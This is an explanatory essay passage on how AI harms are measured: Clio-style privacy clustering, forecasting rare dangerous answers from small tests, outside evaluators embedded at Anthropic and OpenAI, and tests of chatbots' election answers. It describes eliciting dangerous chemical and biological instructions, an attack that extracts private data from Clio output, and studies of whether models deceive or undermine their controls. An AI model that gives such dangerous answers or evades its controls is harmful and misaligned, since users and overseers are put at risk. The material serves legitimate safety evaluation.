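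One AI model records what each user asked for, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar requests, summarizes each group, and discards groups with too few conversations or users. Another model checks the summaries for any remaining private information.

Discarding small groups protects people's privacy but removes rare harms from the results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of discarding groups of fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of a million conversations, that cut-off would remove any pattern rarer than one in 20,000 unless the system had merged it with something more common. Scale helps, because in a sample of 100 million the same cut-off would remove only patterns rarer than one in two million. But a company can't simply lower the cut-off, because smaller groups would give people less protection, and *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that extracts private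 information from Clio's output.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer would rather find a rare harm before releasing a model. If a model answers 1,000 test questions safely, the developer can use the rule of three to rule out only failure rates above 0.3%. A lower rate could still produce many failures when people ask the model billions of questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from each test question.

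AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by asking the question hundreds of times. They can also calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence directly, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might write.

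They then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest questions. Let *p* be the probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. In their experiments, the riskiest questions roughly followed a straight line:

*log(−log p) = c − k × log n*

The developer estimates *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extends the line to a larger *n*. For example, suppose that one test question in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase:

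| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest one gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who saw no dangerous answers in the test could predict that one of 100,000 users' questions would probably break the model after about 60 attempts.

Small risks can also add up even when no single question is very risky. If 100,000 questions each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63%.

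Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions, written by another AI model, that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but it is too imprecise for comparing Waymo with human drivers.

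The method requires close access to the model, not a large number of users, so an outside tester with that access could also use it. In the experiments, the test questions came from the same source as the simulated deployment, but real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest building the tests from past usage, and the company's logs give it an advantage in doing so.

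A developer can take a random sample of recent conversations, have the new model write the next answer in each, and count the bad ones before release. This gives a failure rate for the questions people actually ask. The method has the same weakness as replaying a drive, because the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model. If the new model would have drawn someone deeper into a delusion over 50 messages, a test of one answer may not reveal it. Old conversations also don't include things people will try only because the new model can do them. Jones and colleagues propose also updating the forecast during deployment, which would reduce this problem, but only after people had started using the model.

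### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested AI models without seeing the developers' own records. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it did. It also wrote that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

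METR's first report under this access, published on 5 November, was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised the staff who did the work.

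In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The discrepancy is small, but nobody could have found it without access to the private report.

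The public still has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The evaluators were free to state their main conclusions and to say which ones relied on redacted evidence, which is more than the Dutch vehicle authority has offered the public about FSD.

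OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside groups to work as "embedded assessors", listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

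The fourth group, the research nonprofit Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. OpenAI isn't paying them, but it approves the staff, decides what they can see and can request redactions. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the safety committee of OpenAI's board will get the full report. They will publish what access they asked for and whether they got it.

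Transluce wrote that this was not comparable to the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A similar rule could have delayed an account like the one Tesla's former labelers gave to Reuters.

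These assessments may reveal a lot about how the companies train and test their models, but neither programme has so far checked a company's claims about its users, such as OpenAI's estimates of how many are in distress. OpenAI's assessments focus on training and internal use, and METR's first report from Anthropic was about research speed.

### Testing chatbots on voters' questions

Outsiders can ask a chatbot a thousand questions and grade the answers, so its critics can measure an error rate without the company's help and don't have to rely on anecdotes. They have no comparable way to test a robotaxi.

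In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported such a test for NPR the day before the US midterm elections. A consultancy had put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

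Anthropic objected that the researchers had asked some of their questions through an API, a connection meant for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable because a test should use the product that voters use. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against those on the website and found them comparable. Anthropic could settle this by running the same questions on its website and publishing the answers.

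NPR also ran its own test, in which it got four of five chatbots to list candidates for particular voters, usually after telling them the user was in a hurry. Anthropic responded with usage data from a sample from 21 to 27 September, in which people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. OpenAI objected that NPR's test didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

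How often people ask does matter, since the number of voters who get a bad answer is

*conversations × share that ask the question × share of answers that are bad*

NPR's test, which used few prompts, shows that the last share isn't zero. That is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which is an estimate of the second share. Even 0.01% is 1,000 conversations in every 10 million. The sample also comes from more than a month before the election, when fewer people were deciding how to vote. It doesn't rebut IFPG's finding, because asking whom to vote for is different from asking when registration closes.

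Outside tests also give conflicting results. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found error rates as high as 48%. In another test, reported by CyberScoop, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's contained factual errors in 2025, but neither chatbot made any in the 2026 follow-up. The study behind that report, States United's *AI and Elections*, notes that Google had meanwhile begun to replace written answers with lists of links, which avoid errors such as wrong deadlines by not stating a deadline at all.

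Error rates can vary widely depending on the questions asked and what counts as an error, and only the companies can tell which set of questions is closest to what voters ask. Anthropic could draw a random sample of real questions about voting from its logs, remove the personal details and let IFPG's researchers grade Claude's answers.
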